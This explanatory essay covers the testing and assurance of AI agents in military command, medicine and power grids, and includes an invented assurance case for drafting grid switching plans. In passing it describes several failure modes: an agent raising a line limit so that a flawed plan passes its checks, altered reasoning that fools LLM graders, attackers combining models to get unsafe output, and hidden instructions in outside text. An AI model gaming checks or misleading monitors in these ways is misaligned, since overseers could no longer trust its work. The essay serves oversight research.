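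Mistakes in the argument are easy to miss. If the engineers had accidentally tested last year's version, the claim would still be clear and the results accurate, but the company would know little about the model it was about to install.

### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which uses AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

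Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, asked how much confidence current tests can justify in AI agents used for command and control, the work of directing forces on a mission. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions, in four groups.

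| Group | What ordinary tests assume |
|---|---|
| The system can be specified | Testers can sort its behaviour into classes and try a sample from each. They know in advance what inputs it will receive. Its connections to tools and services are fixed before deployment. |
| The system stays stable | Repeated trials are independent draws from one unchanging process. Results remain valid until someone declares a change. The goal stays the same throughout. |
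| The system can be judged from its parts | Each part behaves in the assembled system as it did in its own tests, so testers can work out what the whole will do. |
| The system can be supervised | A person understands what it is doing and has the authority and time to stop it. |

Richard and colleagues use invented scenarios to show how agents strain these assumptions. An agent that allocates forces might move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or it might move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit" and might test only the harmless one.

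An agent that keeps a map of ships and passes it from one watch to the next has a stability problem. It stores its own guesses alongside the sightings without marking which are which, and those guesses affect what it does later. Its behavior can therefore change while the software version stays the same, so nobody orders a new test.

A planning agent could assign supplies, strikes and reconnaissance to three other agents, each of which plans one task. Each plan might be sound on its own, but together they could require the same forces to be in different places at the same time. Testing each agent separately would not reveal this. The review also cites an experiment in which attackers got unsafe output from a combination of two models 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. This shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Because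 the attackers chose the combination, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in an ordinary team of agents.

An officer supervising the agent may have to approve reassignments that arrive faster as the fighting intensifies. The approval rate will rise if the agent improves or if the officer stops reading them, so Richard and colleagues want armed forces to record rejections and the reasons for them.

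### Why the argument is the weak part

Richard and colleagues think that agents weaken the argument rather than the claims or the evidence. A test shows what one version of a system did under certain conditions, on selected cases and by a particular measure. The argument has to show that the version, conditions, cases and measure all match real use. Suppose engineers test an agent 500 times with an empty memory and find no errors. Three months later, its memory holds thousands of notes from its work, so the 500 results, though still true, describe an earlier version of the system.

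This is mostly convincing, but agents can weaken the evidence too, and a better argument cannot fix that. Agents produce long records of their actions, which testers increasingly use language models to grade. The review cites work in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised these graders' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

The researchers inferred how well each assumption holds from descriptions of tests and agents, and ran no experiments. Classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The review is therefore good evidence of what public testing methods can support, but not of whether any particular military agent is safe.

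### Claims that tests can still support

According to Richard and colleagues, the public record cannot support a broad claim about how an agent will behave as a whole. They derive ten narrower claims and are most hopeful about four kinds, provided that the methods mature:

- the agent is fit for one stated role in stated conditions
- testers can recognise an unsafe sequence of steps even when the final answer looks right
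- software checks high-consequence actions against fixed rules before they take effect
- testers know how much the agent's behaviour normally varies between runs, so they can tell when it has changed

Developers of self-driving cars already state conditions in this way, by listing the roads, speeds and weather their cars can handle. This is harder in war because an enemy will try to create conditions outside the list. It is easier for a grid company, which has a diagram of its network and can use software to calculate the effect of opening a switch.

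Other claims depend on less developed methods. For example, testers want to show that a correction reaches every place where an agent has stored or used a false fact. Many of the proposed methods come from preprints, and nobody has validated them under military conditions.

Richard and colleagues did not assess human supervision, and they call this the largest gap. Assessing it would require experiments with people, which their documents did not cover, and a measured baseline for the agent's own performance. The gap matters because governments promise human oversight as well as testing. Where tests can't settle a question, Richard and colleagues want a named owner for the remaining doubt and defined conditions under which the approval expires.

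### Approving an agent like a person

An opposing view is that nobody can freeze an agent and test it like equipment, so organisations should approve it as they would a person, by its role and record. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a November 2025 proposal by Eric Bressman and colleagues to license medical AI in this way. A system would pass exams and then work under supervision in approved centres, like a trainee doctor. Its licence would specify what it may do and how independently. Each hospital would grant its own permissions, and a board could suspend the licence. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual skills. An agent gains more authority over a skill only after it has shown competence and a person has agreed.

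In *A-CPES*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) come close to this view for power grids. Engineers usually type-test equipment, which means testing a design thoroughly before approving every unit built to it. Zhang and colleagues argue that this also works for conventional optimisation software, because engineers can freeze its goal and constraints. They call such programs "equipment, not people". Engineers cannot freeze an agent in the same way, because its actions depend on what it has read, what it remembers, the tools it has and the other agents it uses.

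But Zhang and colleagues do not conclude that a good record is enough. They propose keeping the agent's permission fixed, rather than the agent itself. The permission would list the kinds of problem the agent may formulate, the constraints it may relax, the limits that every intermediate step must respect and the capacity it may promise to others.

Suppose that on a hot day no plan can supply everyone without overloading a line. An agent might raise that line's limit to get a solution, and the plan would pass if the checking program used the raised limit. A fixed permission would prevent this, as long as the checking program took its limits from the permission rather than from the agent. The proposal is sensible, but Zhang and colleagues have not tested it.

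### What a record can prove

An employer can learn a lot from a person's good record because the same person will do the work. A vendor can replace a model overnight without changing its name, so a good record under that name may belong to a different model.

*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) measured the effect of such changes by giving successive versions of several models the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini's grades exactly matched human grades 55.8% of the time, but those of its successor, GPT-5 mini, matched only 35.6% of the time. With a different set of instructions, the same upgrade raised the match from 39.0% to 45.1%. One new version of Gemini Flash Lite did better overall than its predecessor but misgraded 5.7% of the cases its predecessor had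 graded correctly.

An operator cannot easily predict which cases an upgrade will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) compared several possible warning signs, such as the new model's confidence, and found none that worked for every task. Operators should therefore test and approve a new version as if it were a new model, even if the vendor keeps the old name. The yearly retests in the medical proposal would be too infrequent for a model that changes every few months.

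A long service record can also consist almost entirely of routine days. Zhang and colleagues want an agent to earn more autonomy by performing well in rare conditions rather than by accumulating hours of service, because staff will depend on it most when something unusual happens.

An operator can freeze an agent built on a downloaded model by keeping its weights, instructions and tools fixed and clearing its memory after each job. The claim that this is impossible is therefore also too strong. Engineers can run many identical copies of the frozen agent through thousands of cases, which they could never do with a trainee.

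Zhang and colleagues believe that memory, planning and action are useful only together, so they would object that an agent limited in this way loses its value. Their view is more plausible for some jobs than for others. An agent that reschedules a grid's generators all day may need to remember what worked yesterday. But a model that drafts a plan for switching off a line needs the maintenance request and the current network diagram, which the company can supply each time.

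Operators should treat a model that can do its job without memory as equipment. For an agent that needs memory, an assurance case can include the useful elements of the medical proposal, such as limited duties, a supervised trial and a local power to suspend the agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a similar combination, in which an outside body uses a written case to certify how independently an agent may act. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent or its environment changed.

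### An assurance case for switching plans

Suppose a grid company wants a model to draft switching plans for scheduled maintenance. Each plan lists, in order, the switches workers must operate so that a crew can safely work on a line.

Some research suggests that models can do related work. Chehade and Zhu (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to choose up to three extra lines to open when a utility has shut lines down to prevent wildfires. On a simulated grid with 118 buses, the calculation of currents and voltages failed for half of the model's plans before fine-tuning and fewer than 10% afterwards. But a small conventional neural network trained on the same examples had the lowest failure rate, and the study used only 200 scenarios for training and testing combined. These results support using a model to draft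 plans for other software to check, but not following its plans unchecked.

The company should also apply its existing rules for human-written plans to plans that an agent writes. The *Switching and Clearance Procedure* (2024) of the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal power agency, forbids any change to a switching order after approval. A worker carrying out an order that a colleague wrote must first review and initial it, and must stop if a switch is not in the expected position.

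With invented results and 2,000 plans a year, the assurance case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For planned work on a single line or transformer, fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts that pass the automatic checks contain a dangerous error. This applies to version 7 of the model with its current instructions, the network diagram and the maintenance database, and no other tools or data. |
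| Evidence | The model drafted plans for 3,000 past requests, and none that passed the checks contained a dangerous error. The checking program caught all 300 faults that engineers planted in other plans. In drills, staff caught 54 of 60 dangerous errors planted in drafts. |
| Argument | The requests cover every region and season. The model keeps no memory between jobs, so it starts each one in the state that engineers tested. Conventional software checks every step, and staff review each draft that passes. |
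| Remaining doubt | The diagram may show a switch in the wrong position. Many of the 3,000 requests are alike. Staff may become less careful after months of good drafts. |
| Owner | The head of the control room, who can suspend the model without asking the vendor. |
| Expiry | 1 August 2027, six months after approval, or immediately after a change to anything named in the claim. |

A European company could reuse much of this in its conformity assessment if the system is high-risk. The software has to check every step because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a plan can break a limit on the way to a safe arrangement. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) recommends a similar division of work, in which an agent reports only numbers that a trusted solver has produced and that have passed explicit checks.

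The argument is the easiest part of this case to attack. The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from the 3/*n* rule, which assumes 3,000 independent trials. If the requests involve only 400 lines and transformers, and the model tends to get all the requests about a given one right or all of them wrong, the company has closer to 400 independent trials. The same evidence then supports an upper limit of about 1 in 130, and the number of dangerous drafts that could reach staff rises from two a year to 15.

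Staff would catch most of the dangerous plans. They caught 54 of 60, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80 to 95%. At the low end of that interval they would miss 20%, which means about one dangerous plan every two and a half years in the better case and three a year in the worse one. Checks at the substation would stop some of those, but the company should not count on them to make up for three misses a year. It could instead start with a small group of thoroughly tested lines, or borrow cases from similar utilities.

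The drills provide some of the evidence about supervision that the military review lacks, but people who know they are in a drill probably read more carefully than usual. The company could occasionally plant an error in ordinary work, with a second person ready to withdraw the plan before anyone acts on it.

### Which changes void which evidence

The expiry date guards against slow changes that nobody announces, such as staff becoming less careful. Known changes should void the affected evidence immediately.

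| Change | Evidence it voids | Evidence that still counts |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The 3,000 drafts, and the staff drills if the new model makes different kinds of error | Tests of the checking program |
| New tool that looks up live switch positions | The 3,000 drafts, because the model now works from different information | Tests of the checking program, and the staff drills if the drafts look the same |
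| New tool that operates switches | The whole case, because the claim covers only drafts | Tests of the checking program, as part of a new case |
| New data source, such as contractors' e-mails | The 3,000 drafts, because none involved text from outsiders, which could contain hidden instructions | Tests of the checking program, and usually the staff drills |

Researchers disagree about how much earlier test evidence should still count after an agent changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its tests again, with no exceptions for higher-risk uses. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) explores whether some evidence can be kept, just as software engineers sometimes rerun only the tests that a change could affect.

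This company should redo all 3,000 drafts after any change in the table, because software can compare them with the plans staff used, and engineers need to read only those that differ. The drills take much more staff time, so it is worth checking whether the earlier results still apply before repeating them.

*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the model's exact identifier with every decision and replaying recorded faults after each update. It would accept an update based on whether the new output passes the checking program, rather than how closely its text matches the old output. This is the right test for switching plans because differently worded plans can both be safe.

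Unannounced vendor changes are harder to deal with. In a small trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, with no announced change. The vendor may have changed something, but chance could also explain a single failure.

Some buyers can't retest a model. *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition* (Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase, 2025) describes an agency that tests drones once before a large purchase and cannot inspect or alter the language model inside them. If the vendor later updated the model, the test result would no longer be valid. A grid company's contract should therefore let the company test each update before it is installed and keep the old version until the new one passes.

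Suspending the model also requires staff who can still write plans. For the most autonomous agents, Zhang and colleagues want regular drills in which the operator withdraws the agent and measures whether staff can take over in the same time. For a drafting model, it may be enough for staff to write every tenth plan without it. That would give them 200 plans a year for practice, and engineers could compare the errors in those plans with those in the model's drafts.
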